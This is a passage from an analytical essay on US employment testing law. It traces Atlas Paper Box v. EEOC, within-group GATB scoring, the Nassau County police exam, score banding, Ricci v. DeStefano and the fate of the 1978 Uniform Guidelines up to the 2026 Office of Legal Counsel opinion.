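Atlas did not apply its own rule consistently. It hired 29 white people who had scored below 25, four of them below 20. According to the Justice Department's Supreme Court brief, *Atlas Paper Box Company v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1989), 58 of the 121 had scored below 25, never taken the test, or taken it only after Atlas hired them. The company raised some older white applicants' scores to allow for age, as the publisher recommended, but did not do the same for Black applicants. In 1977 Atlas turned away a Black applicant who had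 scored 23, and it later hired a white applicant with the same score.

The trial judge nevertheless ruled for Atlas. He reasoned that a study of so few clerks would be "statistically meaningless", and he accepted Hunter's testimony that the Wonderlic was valid for all kinds of clerical work. He was right that 30 workers were too few for a useful study.

The appeals court reversed. Hunter had never visited the office or studied its jobs, and the court said that Atlas could not use validity generalization without an on-site investigation to show that its jobs were similar to those in the studies. It cited the "no significant differences" rule from *Albemarle*. The court did not decide whether the Wonderlic, properly used, could be job-related for clerical hiring, and it sent the case back to the trial court.

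Judge Cook, who wrote separately, would have ruled for the EEOC at once. He called Hunter's theory "totally unacceptable" as a matter of law, arguing that it removed the link to a particular job that *Griggs* and *Albemarle* required. It also departed from the psychologists' own published standards, which allowed validity generalization only where the new situation was similar to those already studied.

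The evidence on similarity was more mixed than the majority's opinion suggests. Another of Atlas's experts, Mickey Petty, had reviewed descriptions of the company's clerical jobs and judged them similar enough to the jobs in published Wonderlic studies. The EEOC's own expert seems to have agreed. Judge Cook dismissed the descriptions because they were employees' informal accounts of their work. In any case, he thought Atlas's larger problem was that a study of the test could not justify a hiring system that skipped the test or ignored the score for almost half of the people hired.

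### Did the ruling ban the method?

Atlas asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the Sixth Circuit had made validity generalization illegal and required every employer to run a local study. The government replied that the court had done neither. In the Justice Department's reading, an employer could rely on studies from elsewhere if it showed that the jobs were similar, which required some study of what its own workers did. The ruling did not specify how similar the jobs had to be or how detailed the study of them should be. The government also said it was too early for the Supreme Court to take up the question because other courts had barely considered it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

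The government had reasons to prefer a narrow reading, since it wanted the Supreme Court to let the EEOC's victory stand and its own Employment Service was then using validity generalization in most states. But the narrow reading also fits the majority's words better. The majority objected to validity generalization "under these circumstances" and left open the proper use of the Wonderlic, while only Judge Cook rejected the theory outright.

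A psychologist could have met the requirement in a few days by interviewing 30 clerks. It resembles the 1978 Guidelines' rule for borrowed studies, which called for a job analysis at both sites. Validity generalization kept some of its commercial appeal because employers could still skip the local statistical study, but they had to examine the job.

Hunter would have answered that a visit was pointless, because clerical jobs vary too little for the differences to matter. Later research partly supports him, and a visit could not have shown whether the correlation at Atlas was .15 or .30. But it might have shown that Atlas was using a secretary's passing score for telephone operators.

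### How strong did the link have to be?

No court fixed a minimum validity coefficient, but judges often looked for about .30. Judge Cook quoted the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which wrote in 1985 that courts generally accept coefficients above .30. He noted that judges often want a higher figure when the disparate impact is large. In the Wonderlic studies that Petty collected, correlations averaged .25 for current workers and .15 for applicants who were tested and then followed up.

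This meant the disputed corrections could affect whether a court accepted a test. Hunter's correction for unreliable ratings would raise .25 to .32, just above .30, and his correction for range restriction would raise it well above .30. Judge Cook noted the EEOC expert's objection that Hunter had also left out the weaker studies of applicants when making his corrections. A judge who accepted .30 as a rough standard was therefore also deciding, perhaps without realizing it, a technical dispute that psychologists had not settled.

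In *Melendez v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a judgment for a Hispanic applicant who had failed the phone company's general aptitude test. Evidence at trial indicated that the test predicted job performance only about 3% better than chance. If that figure means the share of the variation in performance associated with the scores, the correlation was about .17. That is close to the average of .16, before corrections, that researchers have found in studies from this century. Illinois Bell may therefore have lost with a test that was typical of its kind.

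### When borrowed evidence worked

Employers who relied on evidence from elsewhere did best in court when someone had carefully studied the occupation and the employer used the test as its publisher advised. Richmond supported its firefighter test with a study of firefighters. The Mississippi office supported its nurse aide test with studies of nurse aides, and federal instructions told its staff how to interpret the scores and not to exclude anyone on scores alone. Atlas, by contrast, relied on published studies of clerical jobs in general, did no proper analysis of its own, and set a passing score up to seven points higher than the publisher suggested.

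A more recent case from Buffalo, New York, fits the first half of this pattern. The city promoted firefighters to lieutenant in 1998 and 2002 using exams that the state's civil service department had written after surveying fire departments around the state. Black firefighters sued and, according to IPMA-HR, an association of public personnel managers, called the state's job analysis an "other cities guess" because Buffalo was far larger than the other cities in the study. The trial judge applied the *Guardians* standard and gave weight to how consistent the findings were across those cities. In 2012 the Second Circuit upheld the ruling for Buffalo, two to one.

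The burden of proof also explains some of the difference. The judges in *Friend* and *Pegues* faulted the plaintiffs for not naming a difference between the jobs, while the court in *Atlas* faulted the employer for not showing that the jobs were alike. A plaintiff without access to the original study will struggle to name a difference, and an employer that has never analyzed its jobs will struggle to show a similarity, so the side that had to produce the missing evidence tended to lose. Title VII supports the approach in *Atlas* once a plaintiff has proved disparate impact, because the employer must then show that the test is job-related.

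Courts also considered the kind of job. The Sixth Circuit had said in 1981 that it would be more lenient about hiring standards for jobs that affect public safety, such as airline pilots, and stricter about jobs that need little skill. Judge Cook put Atlas's clerical jobs in the low-skill group. Most of the employers who won with borrowed evidence were hiring for fire departments or nursing, so some of their success may reflect judges' caution about public safety. That caution didn't always lead judges to accept a test, as the case over New York City's police exam shows.

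These are only a handful of cases, and most disputes over tests never reached a published opinion. The company in *Atlas* might have lost even with excellent evidence for the Wonderlic, because it had hired 121 white people and no Black people, and had waived its own passing score for 29 of the people it hired. A judge with no training in statistics could understand those facts much more easily than whether Hunter had corrected the correlations properly.

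## What happened when tests were designed around the numbers?

The 1978 Guidelines required employers to justify a test only if it had a disparate impact, so changing the selection rates was often cheaper than running a validation study. The change did not necessarily make the test a better predictor.

An employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule by lowering a test's pass mark. Suppose white applicants score one standard deviation higher than Black applicants on average. If the pass mark is the white average, 50% of white applicants and 16% of Black applicants will pass, a ratio of 0.32. If the employer lowers the mark by two standard deviations, 98% and 84% will pass, and the ratio rises to 0.86, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. The test now rejects few applicants, and the agencies will no longer ask whether it works.

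Other organizations changed the rates in other ways. The Employment Service altered the scores on the GATB, Nassau County in New York altered the content of a police exam, and New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of an exam.

### Ranking applicants within their own group

By 1980 the Employment Service believed that the GATB could predict performance in nearly every job. But Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. According to Gottfredson, the Service feared that most employers would avoid a test with such a large disparate impact. It therefore adopted within-group scoring, which reports a score as a percentile within the applicant's racial group.

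*Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1989 review, describes how the Service converted an applicant's raw score for each job family into a percentile, using separate tables for Black, Hispanic and "other" applicants, who were mainly white and Asian. The tables were based on the scores of workers in each group who had taken the GATB in validation studies.

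In job family I (setting up machines, precision work), a raw score of 300 became the 79th percentile for a Black applicant, the 62nd for a Hispanic applicant and the 38th for anyone else. Local offices referred people in order of percentile, so the Black applicant was referred first. In job family IV (analyzing, compiling, computing), a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 were both at the 70th percentile, so they had the same priority.

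Offices could then refer about the same share of each group, however large the gap in raw scores. The Service knew this would lower employers' productivity somewhat, but it reasoned that employers who feared lawsuits would balance their workforces anyway, often by more damaging methods. If an employer is going to hire from each group at equal rates, choosing the top scorers in each group loses the least predictive power.

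Applicants never knew about the adjustment, and employers received a percentile that didn't identify the applicant's group. The National Academies' committee worried that employers would assume that two people with the same percentile had the same raw score and expected performance.

When the Justice Department learned of the practice, it threatened to sue. William Bradford Reynolds, who headed its civil rights division, considered the scoring intentional racial discrimination. In 1986 the two agencies agreed that the Service would stop expanding the system until a National Academies committee had reviewed the test and its scoring.

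### The argument from selection errors

The committee defended adjusting the scores. Its main example was a study of 136 carpenters who took the GATB and received ratings from their supervisors. The committee used arbitrary cutoffs to classify them as passing or failing the test and as good or poor workers.

| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
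| Good workers | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor workers | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

An employer wants to know how well the people who pass a test will do the job. Among the carpenters who passed, 13% of white carpenters and 38% of Black carpenters were poor workers. By that measure, the test was too generous to Black carpenters.

A good carpenter wants to know the chance of passing. Among good carpenters, 15% of the white carpenters and 50% of the Black carpenters failed the test. By that measure, the test was unfair to Black carpenters.

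A test can be fair in both ways only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same spread of scores and performance. The committee stressed that the errors were not racial in origin, because any good worker with a low score risks rejection, but low scores were more common among Black applicants. It concluded that the test's failings should not fall most heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination".

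The size of the adjustment follows from the test's validity. Let m be the gap between two groups' average scores and r the validity coefficient, with everything in standard deviations. If scores predict performance in the same way for both groups, the gap in performance is only r × m. That performance gap in turn accounts for only r² × m of the gap in scores. Workers who perform equally well therefore still differ in their scores by

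m × (1 − r²).

When two groups' average test scores differ by 1 standard deviation and the test's validity is .30, equally good workers from the two groups still differ by .91 standard deviations on average. Adding .91 to the lower group's scores would give good workers in both groups about the same chance of referral. Within-group scoring removes the whole gap, so its effect is nearly the same. The committee slightly preferred it because it was simpler.

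Several personnel psychologists, including Schmidt, attacked the argument. Gottfredson gathered the main objections. One was that the adjustment would go to every Black and Hispanic applicant, while the errors affected low scorers of all races. Another was that the committee treated everyone above a minimum standard as equally good, although good white workers tended to outperform good Black workers.

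She also calculated what would happen if the carpenters' scores were adjusted until good Black workers failed about as often as good white ones. Six more good Black carpenters would pass, but so would 12 more poor ones. Of the 31 Black carpenters who would then pass, 17 would be poor workers. The sample was small, and the result depends heavily on whether the supervisors' ratings were fair. They had rated 64% of the Black carpenters as poor, compared with 22% of the white ones.

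Critics also accused the committee of underestimating the GATB's validity, which would make the required adjustment too large. The dispute matters little here, because the adjustment would be 91% of the gap with the committee's validity estimate of .30 and still 80% with Hunter's .45.

The critics had a stronger case when they objected to the committee's claim that selection errors gave "scientific grounds" for adjustment. Statistics can show how often each kind of error happens, but not which matters more. Statistics also cannot show that the critics were right to prefer judging a test by how the people who pass it perform.

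The committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When the public noticed, the sponsors of the 1991 bill, who were already denying that it was a quota bill, accepted a ban. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting test scores, using different cutoff scores or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Employers still had a reason to close the gap, because they still had to defend tests with a disparate impact, but they could no longer do it by adjusting scores.

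### A police exam assembled after the applicants had taken it

In 1977, the Justice Department sued Nassau County, a suburb of New York City, for discrimination in police hiring. The settlement required the county to use an exam that either had no disparate impact or had been validated. The 1983 and 1987 exams both had severe disparate impacts, and the Justice Department challenged both. Education Week (1985) covered the government's charges against Educational Testing Service's 1983 exam.

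In 1990 the two sides agreed to design the next exam together. They appointed ten experts, five of them hired by the Justice Department. *Racially Gerrymandering the Content of Police Tests* (1996) is the most detailed account of their work. It was written by a critic, Gottfredson, who drew on the designers' technical report.

The designers analyzed the job and found that more of its critical skills fell under reasoning and judgment than under any other category. They then assembled 25 trial tests: three video exercises, a reading test, a map-reading test and 20 personality scales. More than 25,000 applicants took all 25 in 1994. The designers checked which tests predicted performance only after that, by comparing the scores of 508 serving officers with their performance ratings.

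Test developers normally validate a test before they give it to applicants. In their report, the designers said giving the test first would help them create a "potentially less adverse alternative", since they could see how real applicants did before choosing what to count. They later said they had wanted to keep the test secure.

They kept ten tests that they judged to be related to the ratings: eight personality scales, the reading test and a video exercise on judging situations. White applicants outscored Black applicants by .57 of a standard deviation on reading and .41 on the video exercise, but by no more than .12 on any of the eight personality scales. The designers then compared several combinations, including these:

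| Combination | Correlation with ratings | Designers' corrected figure | Black pass rate ÷ white pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight personality scales, reading and video | .24 | .31 | 0.62 |
| Eight personality scales only | .22 | .29 | 0.82 |
| Eight personality scales, reading as pass-fail | .23 | .35 | 0.77 |

Only the personality scales, used alone, satisfied the four-fifths rule. The designers did not recommend using them alone because they feared this would admit recruits who would fail at the police academy. They chose the last combination and set the reading pass mark at the level of the lowest 1% of serving officers in the study. Failing the reading test did not disqualify an applicant, because the final score combined all nine parts.

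### Was the Nassau exam any good?

Gottfredson argued that the exam left out what the designers' own analysis had found most important. Six of the 25 trial tests were supposed to measure reasoning or judgment. The final exam kept only one of them, a personality scale called Openness to Experience, which the designers defined as covering commitment to work and willingness to learn.

Her statistical objection was that the designers had not allowed enough for luck. When researchers look for the best way to combine 25 tests, the result partly fits accidents in the data. With 508 officers, even 25 worthless tests would produce a combined correlation of about .22. The designers corrected for this by reducing the correlation for all 25 tests from .30 to .20. They then gave every smaller combination the same .20, though all of them had started below .30. Applying the same correction to the chosen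 combination's .23 would leave only about .06. Schmidt, who also reviewed the report, estimated the exam's corrected validity at about .14 instead of .35. The designers later admitted using the wrong formula.

The judge who approved the exam in 1995 did not know this. A Justice Department lawyer testified that the new exam was twice as valid as the 1987 one, comparing the new exam's corrected validity of .35 with an uncorrected .12 to .17 for the old one.

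The Justice Department, the county and the designers rejected the criticism, maintaining that the exam measured essential qualities for police work without a disparate impact on minority hiring (Rachlin, 1997, *Nassau County's Police Entrance Exam*). The designers defended the reading mark by noting that the five officers with the lowest scores all had at least two years of college credit. Their own data also gave little reason to count reading more heavily. Before adjustments, the reading test and the video exercise correlated .08 on average with the ratings, the same as the eight personality scales.

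Gottfredson replied that the designers had used poor measures of ability. For instance, applicants received the reading passages up to a month before the exam. She also argued that supervisors seldom see patrol officers at work, so their ratings are a weak measure of reasoning. Her fears about the exam's effect on the force were predictions, supported by anecdotes about the first top scorers. But the designers had set out to reduce the disparate impact while maintaining validity, and they never published the figures needed to show that they had done so.

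Sixty-eight white and Latino applicants, both men and women, sued the county, arguing that an exam designed to help Black applicants necessarily discriminated against them. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). The county had scored everyone the same way, and the court held that an intent to remedy the disparate impact of earlier exams was not an intent to discriminate against other applicants. Section 106 did not apply either, since the county had not treated anyone's answers differently because of race. The appeals court did not have to decide whether the exam picked good officers.

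Changing the exam did not end the disparities in hiring. Newsday found that only 36 of 2,508 Black applicants became officers in the six years after a 2012 exam. This was partly because background checks and other later steps in one or both Long Island counties rejected minority applicants at higher rates. The company behind Nassau's later exams agreed in 2016 to compare officers hired over 25 years with their scores on the tests used to hire them. That comparison could have tested both sides' claims about the 1994 exam.

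Newsday's *What's the right answer on the test?* also asked experts about a sample statement from Nassau's 2018 exam about preferring short articles to lengthy documents. Leaetta Hough, one of the psychologists who had defended the 1994 exam, thought preferring short articles suggested an active, practical person. Patrick McKay, a professor of industrial psychology, thought preferring lengthy documents suggested an open mind.

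### Treating close scores as ties

Employers could also keep a test's content and scores the same but change how they used the results. Under test score banding, an employer treats applicants with close scores as tied. The argument for banding resembles the Second Circuit's objection to ranking New York City police candidates who were a point or two apart.

The band's width depends on the test's reliability, meaning how consistently it measures the same person. In standard deviations of the scores, the usual width is

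width = 1.96 × √(2 × (1 − reliability)).

The Wonderlic has a reliability of .88, so its band is .96 of a standard deviation wide. That is about as wide as the average gap between Black and white test-takers, which Gottfredson puts at .97. A less reliable test has a wider band, which makes it easier to equalize hiring rates.

On an exam where one person's score typically varies by 3 points, the band would be about 8 points wide. If the top score were 96, everyone who scored 88 or higher would be tied. Treating 96 and 95 as equal is reasonable, but a candidate with 96 has about a 97% chance of being better at what the exam measures than one with 88.

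Banding changes hiring rates most when the employer picks minority applicants first within the band and moves the band down each time it hires the top scorer. Gottfredson found that supporters recommended this version most often. She objected that banding ignores job performance. An employer does not need to be 95% sure that one applicant is better, because on average it gains by choosing the higher scorer.

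### Discarding the results

New Haven gave written and oral exams in 2003 to firefighters seeking promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and discarded the results. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them, 5–4. The Court held that an employer may not throw out results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that using them would make it liable for disparate impact, and that New Haven lacked that basis.

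After *Ricci*, an employer that wanted to abandon a test had to produce evidence against it, for example that the test was not job-related. *Ricci v DeStefano Brief Amici Curiae*, which supported the city, argued that New Haven had such evidence because the weights given to the written and oral parts were arbitrary and the exams' designer had conceded that they did not try to measure command presence, an important quality in a fire officer.

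The Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. It is unclear whether Nassau's exam fits that description, because its designers chose what to count after 25,000 people had taken the test but before anyone had received a score. *Hayden* allowed this ten years before *Ricci*, and a court today might not.

### Better tests or emptier ones?

Defenders of these practices can cite the statute, under which an employer can lose a case if it refuses an equally good alternative with less disparate impact. Designers cannot find such alternatives without comparing groups' scores. The older exams were also not always worth protecting. Brodin argues in *Discriminatory Job Knowledge Tests, Police Promotions* that exams on memorized police manuals have little to do with success as a sergeant, yet are fairly easy to defend in court with content evidence.

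Critics reply that score gaps mostly reflect gaps in skills the job requires, so a designer who removes them also stops the test from measuring those skills. In 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and argued that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Nassau's exam would probably fail that standard.

The two sides would agree on a new test that predicted performance as well as the old one with a smaller score gap between groups. They disagree about whether designers have found such a test, which is a question of evidence. Within-group scoring and minority preference within bands are not presented as more accurate measurement, so they are better judged as openly political choices. Nassau's designers claimed to have maintained validity, but the published numbers do not show that they did.

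### What outsiders could detect

Changing the score is easy to detect with the right records. Anyone with the GATB's conversion tables could see that the same raw score produced three different percentiles. Without the tables, the percentile on an applicant's record showed nothing wrong, and the equal referral rates looked like success. Section 106 now gives investigators a simple check, since two people with the same answers should receive the same result.

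Outsiders can spot an unusually low pass mark if the employer publishes the mark and the pass rate. They quickly spotted Nassau's reading standard, which was in the technical report.

Changing the comparison group is harder to notice. The company in the earlier example hires 100 of 200 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, so the hiring rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.60. If it first rejects 10 white and 30 Black applicants for incomplete forms and leaves them out of the count, the rates become 53% and 43%, and the ratio rises to 0.81. The company now satisfies the four-fifths rule, although it hired the same people. To detect the change, an outsider would need a list of everyone who applied and the step at which each person dropped out.

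Changing the content is the hardest to detect, because the employer scores everyone by the same rule. To detect it, an outsider would need results for every part the designers tried, including the discarded ones. In Nassau the technical report was about 200 pages, plus hundreds of pages of appendices, and critics used it to reconstruct much of what had happened. But the designers left out the unadjusted correlations and the weights given to each part. The Justice Department, which would normally have challenged a weak exam, had helped design this one.

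Applicants in neighboring Suffolk County had even less information. In 2000 they alleged that the county had manipulated the scoring of its police exam and removed the parts that tested mental ability. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* records that the applicants asked to have their experts see the validation studies. The judge dismissed the case at the joint request of the county and the Justice Department.

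## Who controlled the standards, and why did they go unrevised until 2026?

Four federal agencies controlled the text of the 1978 Guidelines, and psychologists supplied much of its technical vocabulary. Over the next forty years, psychologists published seven new editions of their own standards, while the agencies did not revise the Guidelines. Several agencies had to agree to any change, and many people who disliked parts of the text had reason to fear that a new version would be worse for them.

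### Two federal rulebooks

In its first guidelines, a short text from 1966, the EEOC mostly told employers to validate written tests. The Labor Department wrote more detailed rules in 1968 for companies with federal contracts. The EEOC went further in 1970 with new guidelines that counted scored interviews, application forms and education requirements as tests. Their main author was William Enneis, the EEOC's senior industrial psychologist, who also testified in discrimination lawsuits.

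In 1972 Congress created a council of agencies to sort out their overlapping duties, and the council tried to write one set of guidelines for the whole government. Disagreements had instead produced two sets by the end of 1976, according to the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), which introduced the final guidelines. The Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission had one set, and the EEOC kept its own from 1970. A company with federal contracts could have to follow one set for the Labor Department and the other for the EEOC.

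The three agencies' version was probably easier on employers. Civil rights groups and the big industrial unions both disliked it, and the unions preferred the EEOC's 1970 text to any later draft. The Civil Service Commission also had a stake as an employer, since it wrote tests for federal jobs, including Test 21, which the Supreme Court considered in *Washington v. Davis*.

In 1977 the Carter administration pushed the agencies to agree. They published a joint draft that December, received more than 200 written comments and held a hearing the following April. The table lists some of the main requests and what came of them.

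| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never investigate a single test if the overall totals are balanced | Employers | Refused, though the agencies said they would rarely do so |
| Replace the four-fifths rule with a test of statistical significance | Some employers and psychologists | Refused |
| Drop studies of whether a test is fair to each group | Some employers and psychologists | Refused |
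| Accept content evidence for more kinds of test | The industrial psychologists' division | Granted for knowledge and skills the job requires, refused for mental processes nobody can observe |
| Rewrite the section on construct evidence | The American Psychological Association (APA) and business groups | Granted |
| Reduce paperwork | Employers, with support from President Carter | Simpler records for employers with fewer than 100 workers |
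| Exempt apprenticeships and university faculty | Building trades unions and a higher education council | Refused |

Psychologists also warned that the draft encouraged employers to use invalid tests as long as the tests had no disparate impact. The agencies reworded the section to say that every procedure should be as job-related as possible, but they still let employers eliminate a test's disparate impact instead of validating it. Nassau County's exam was later an example of what the psychologists had warned about.

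### What the psychologists asked for

The APA and two educational associations published joint recommendations for test developers in the 1950s. These grew into the Standards for Educational and Psychological Tests, whose 1974 edition the Guidelines cite as a model. In 1975 the APA's division for industrial psychologists, which later became SIOP, published its own guide to hiring tests, the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures. One of its co-authors was also the main author of the 1974 Standards. The division had about 1,400 members that year, probably including most of the country's practicing industrial psychologists.

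Both documents were meant as ideals, and said that a psychologist could do competent work without meeting every item. But judges were starting to treat the items as requirements. In *Washington v. Davis*, the division's executive committee complained to the Supreme Court that lower courts were using the professional standards and the EEOC's guidelines as an all-or-nothing checklist, and were throwing out good studies along with bad ones. The committee argued that each validation study was applied research that had to suit the job, the workers and the employer's resources. It also cited Judge Henry Friendly's 1973 warning that "the preferred method of today may be the rejected one of tomorrow."

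The committee took no position on who should win the case, but said it largely agreed with the American Society for Personnel Administration, whose members ran employers' personnel departments.

Educational Testing Service also filed a brief, arguing that there was no single best way to validate a test and that judges should ask two separate questions: whether the employer had a legitimate interest in a skill or kind of knowledge, and whether the test measured it well. Statistics would matter mainly for the second question. A police department could then defend a reading test by showing that recruits must read and that the test measures reading, even if good readers did not become better officers. This approach would have been convenient for the organization as a test developer. It had recently written two police tests and told the Court that the ruling might affect them.

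Flexible rules suit both scientists whose methods are still improving and vendors whose evidence is weak. A judge reading these briefs could not easily tell which motive a brief reflected, and in some cases it was probably both.

The people involved also moved between the institutions. Albert Maslow was working for the Civil Service Commission when he gave an affidavit that the police department used to defend Test 21. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, he was directing the center for occupational testing at Educational Testing Service, which said it did not endorse his testimony. Mary Tenopyr, who had also given an affidavit and had once worked for one of the parties, sat on the division's executive committee but took no part in the division's brief. John Hunter designed the Employment Service's use of the GATB, testified for the federal government in *Pegues*, and later testified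 for Atlas Paper Box against the EEOC.

None of this shows that anyone gave dishonest advice. Few people understood validation, and most of them made a living from it, so an agency that wanted expert help had to get it from people with a financial interest in the rules.

### How law and psychology shaped each other

The sociologist Robin Stryker and colleagues, in *Employment Discrimination Law and Industrial Psychology* (2012), call this relationship "co-production". Judges used psychologists' ideas as reasons for legal rules, and those rules gave psychologists jobs and research questions. For example, Title VII set off a wave of research on whether tests worked equally well for Black and white workers.

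In this account, the problem is that law and psychology accumulate knowledge differently. A science is supposed to discard earlier findings when better ones arrive, but once a court has built an idea from psychology into a precedent, later courts follow it even if psychologists have changed their minds. For example, the "no significant differences" rule from *Albemarle* fitted what most psychologists believed in 1975 about how much workplaces differed. The Sixth Circuit still applied it to Atlas Paper Box in 1989, twelve years after Schmidt and Hunter began publishing their evidence against that belief.

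Lauren Edelman, another sociologist, gave a more critical account. Discrimination laws are vague about what an employer must do, so employers create policies and procedures that look like compliance. Lawyers and personnel managers recommend them to one another until they seem like ordinary good practice. Judges then begin to treat these procedures as a sign that an employer does not discriminate, whether or not they work. In 1999, Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger gave the example of internal grievance procedures, which employers had adopted partly in the hope of avoiding lawsuits. In 1998, the Supreme Court had made them part of a defense to some harassment claims. Edelman and colleagues later examined about 1,000 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures.

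Edelman's theory fits the "bottom line" policy well. Employers were the first to argue that balanced totals were enough, and in 1978 the agencies made that argument their general enforcement policy. But the Supreme Court rejected it as a defense in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

It fits validation studies less well. The judges in *Albemarle*, the New York City police case and *Atlas* looked closely at the employers' validation evidence and found it inadequate. The risk of empty compliance was greater in the many cases that never reached a judge, where just having a report on file might be enough to satisfy an investigator.

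### Was it capture?

The 1978 text is poor evidence that the profession or the industry captured its regulators. The psychologists lost several arguments, employers lost most of theirs, and the agencies kept requirements that made tests more expensive to defend. If the profession had controlled the text, it would surely have revised it when its views changed.

The psychologists were also partly right. They had said that courts expected small studies to show more than such studies could, and later research on sampling error supported them. They doubted that tests were commonly valid for one racial group but not for another, and that doubt has mostly held up.

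But the profession overestimated for decades how well ability tests predicted performance. Sackett and colleagues later found that Hunter's corrected figures were too high. The outdated Guidelines did not contain those figures, but they might well have if the agencies had adopted the profession's view in the 1990s.

The Employment Service's GATB program is a better example of capture, or something close to it. The agency both ran and promoted the program, relied on one expert's estimates, and stopped expanding it only when the Justice Department objected to its scoring.

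### What the old text still required

After 1978, new editions of the Standards came out in 1985, 1999 and 2014, and new editions of the Principles in 1980, 1987, 2003 and 2018. Employers and their consultants therefore had to satisfy a federal text that fell further behind current practice.

The Guidelines never mentioned meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies and includes validity generalization. The agencies had allowed for new methods but never said whether meta-analysis qualified, so employers had to find out in court.

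The text also set separate requirements for each of its three kinds of evidence. By 1999 the Standards treated validity as a single question of how well all the evidence supports a particular use of the scores. An employer with some evidence of each kind might have a persuasive case under the Standards but meet none of the three sets of federal requirements.

The rules on fairness were the most disputed. In the 1960s many psychologists suspected that some tests predicted performance for white workers but not for Black workers. The Civil Service Commission's study of Test 21 seemed to be an example. According to Educational Testing Service, the study found that high scores went with better job ratings among white recruits, but found no similar link among Black recruits. By 1975 newer research had cast serious doubt on these differences in prediction. The agencies acknowledged the debate but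 kept the fairness requirement, pointing out that the APA's own Standards told test users to look into fairness when groups performed differently.

The GATB studies later showed that the concern had some basis. But the requirement made many borrowed studies hard to use, because otherwise good studies often included too few minority workers for a fairness investigation.

Other parts of the text remained sound. The documentation rules called for employers to explain any correction for unreliable ratings or range restriction and to report the uncorrected correlation. The same rule would have helped readers of research on ability tests, because the dispute over Hunter's .45 was about the size of those corrections.

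### Why nobody changed it

The agencies passed up several chances to revise the Guidelines. In 1984 the EEOC's chairman, Clarence Thomas, said that he wanted to make major changes to them. Congress held hearings on the EEOC's enforcement policies the next year, at which the psychologist Benjamin Schneider testified.

The next attempt was much narrower and concerned who counted as an applicant. Calculating a selection rate requires a count of applicants, and by 2000 thousands of people could email a résumé to a company without applying for a particular job. The White House budget office asked the agencies to consider what the Internet had changed, and in 2004 they proposed new questions and answers on the definition. The Labor Department adopted its own definition for federal contractors in 2005, but the EEOC never finished the joint version.

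People outside the agencies kept asking for changes. In 2006 David Copus, a former EEOC lawyer who had gone on to represent employers, sent the Labor Department a memorandum on validating cognitive ability tests. In 2011 the psychologists Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks called the Guidelines a detriment to their field.

The recordkeeping rules also needed periodic approval from the budget office. NT Lakis, a law firm that advises employers, reported that the office extended its approval for three years when the Guidelines were 45 years old, or about 2023. Because these reviews concerned paperwork, they gave the agencies a regular deadline without making them reconsider the science.

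Each of the four agencies had put its own copy of the Guidelines into its regulations, so an agency that revised its copy alone would have brought back the conflict of 1976. Waiting for all four to agree was easier. The delay did the agencies very little harm, but employers had to pay to meet outdated validation requirements and bad tests harmed applicants.

Civil rights lawyers had good reason to prefer the old text. It required evidence about the particular job, which gave them grounds to challenge employers that relied on validity generalization, and in 1988 the lawyer Richard Seymour published a long article on how to do so. An administration hostile to disparate impact claims might have removed that advantage if it had revised the text.

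Some employers also had reasons to keep the Guidelines. Large companies had paid for systems that followed them, and their lawyers knew how investigators would read them. NT Lakis called the old text "as relevant as ever", partly because employers had begun to use AI in hiring. Consultants who sold local studies also benefited from rules that made such studies the safest option. It is hard to say how much any of these groups did to prevent a revision, and they may have had no reason to ask for one.

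### The federal withdrawal

The end came from politics and constitutional law rather than psychology. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1965 order under which the Labor Department policed hiring by federal contractors. In February, the Justice Department dropped several lawsuits over police and fire department hiring tests, and in April the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. By the end of September, the EEOC was closing its remaining disparate impact complaints.

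The EEOC could not change its formal rules for much of 2025 because it had too few members to vote. The president had removed two Democratic commissioners, leaving the commission without a quorum, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel. A new Republican appointment restored the quorum and gave the agency a majority that wanted to rescind the old guidance.

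In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether disparate impact law was constitutional as the EEOC applied it. On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel answered that it was not. The office reasoned that almost every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers will be tempted to balance their workforces by race to avoid expensive litigation. It said the government may not pressure employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do itself. To avoid finding the statute unconstitutional, the office read it as a way to detect intentional discrimination that is hard to prove directly.

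Under this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are "presumptively job-related". A rejected applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well. If people could reasonably disagree about the alternative's cost or effectiveness, the applicant loses.

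The office also criticized the Guidelines' paperwork requirements. It counted 34 "essential" items that an employer had to document for criterion-related evidence, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence. A report that left one out was incomplete unless the employer could justify the omission. The office cited a popular 192-page manual as a sign that ordinary employers could not understand the rules.

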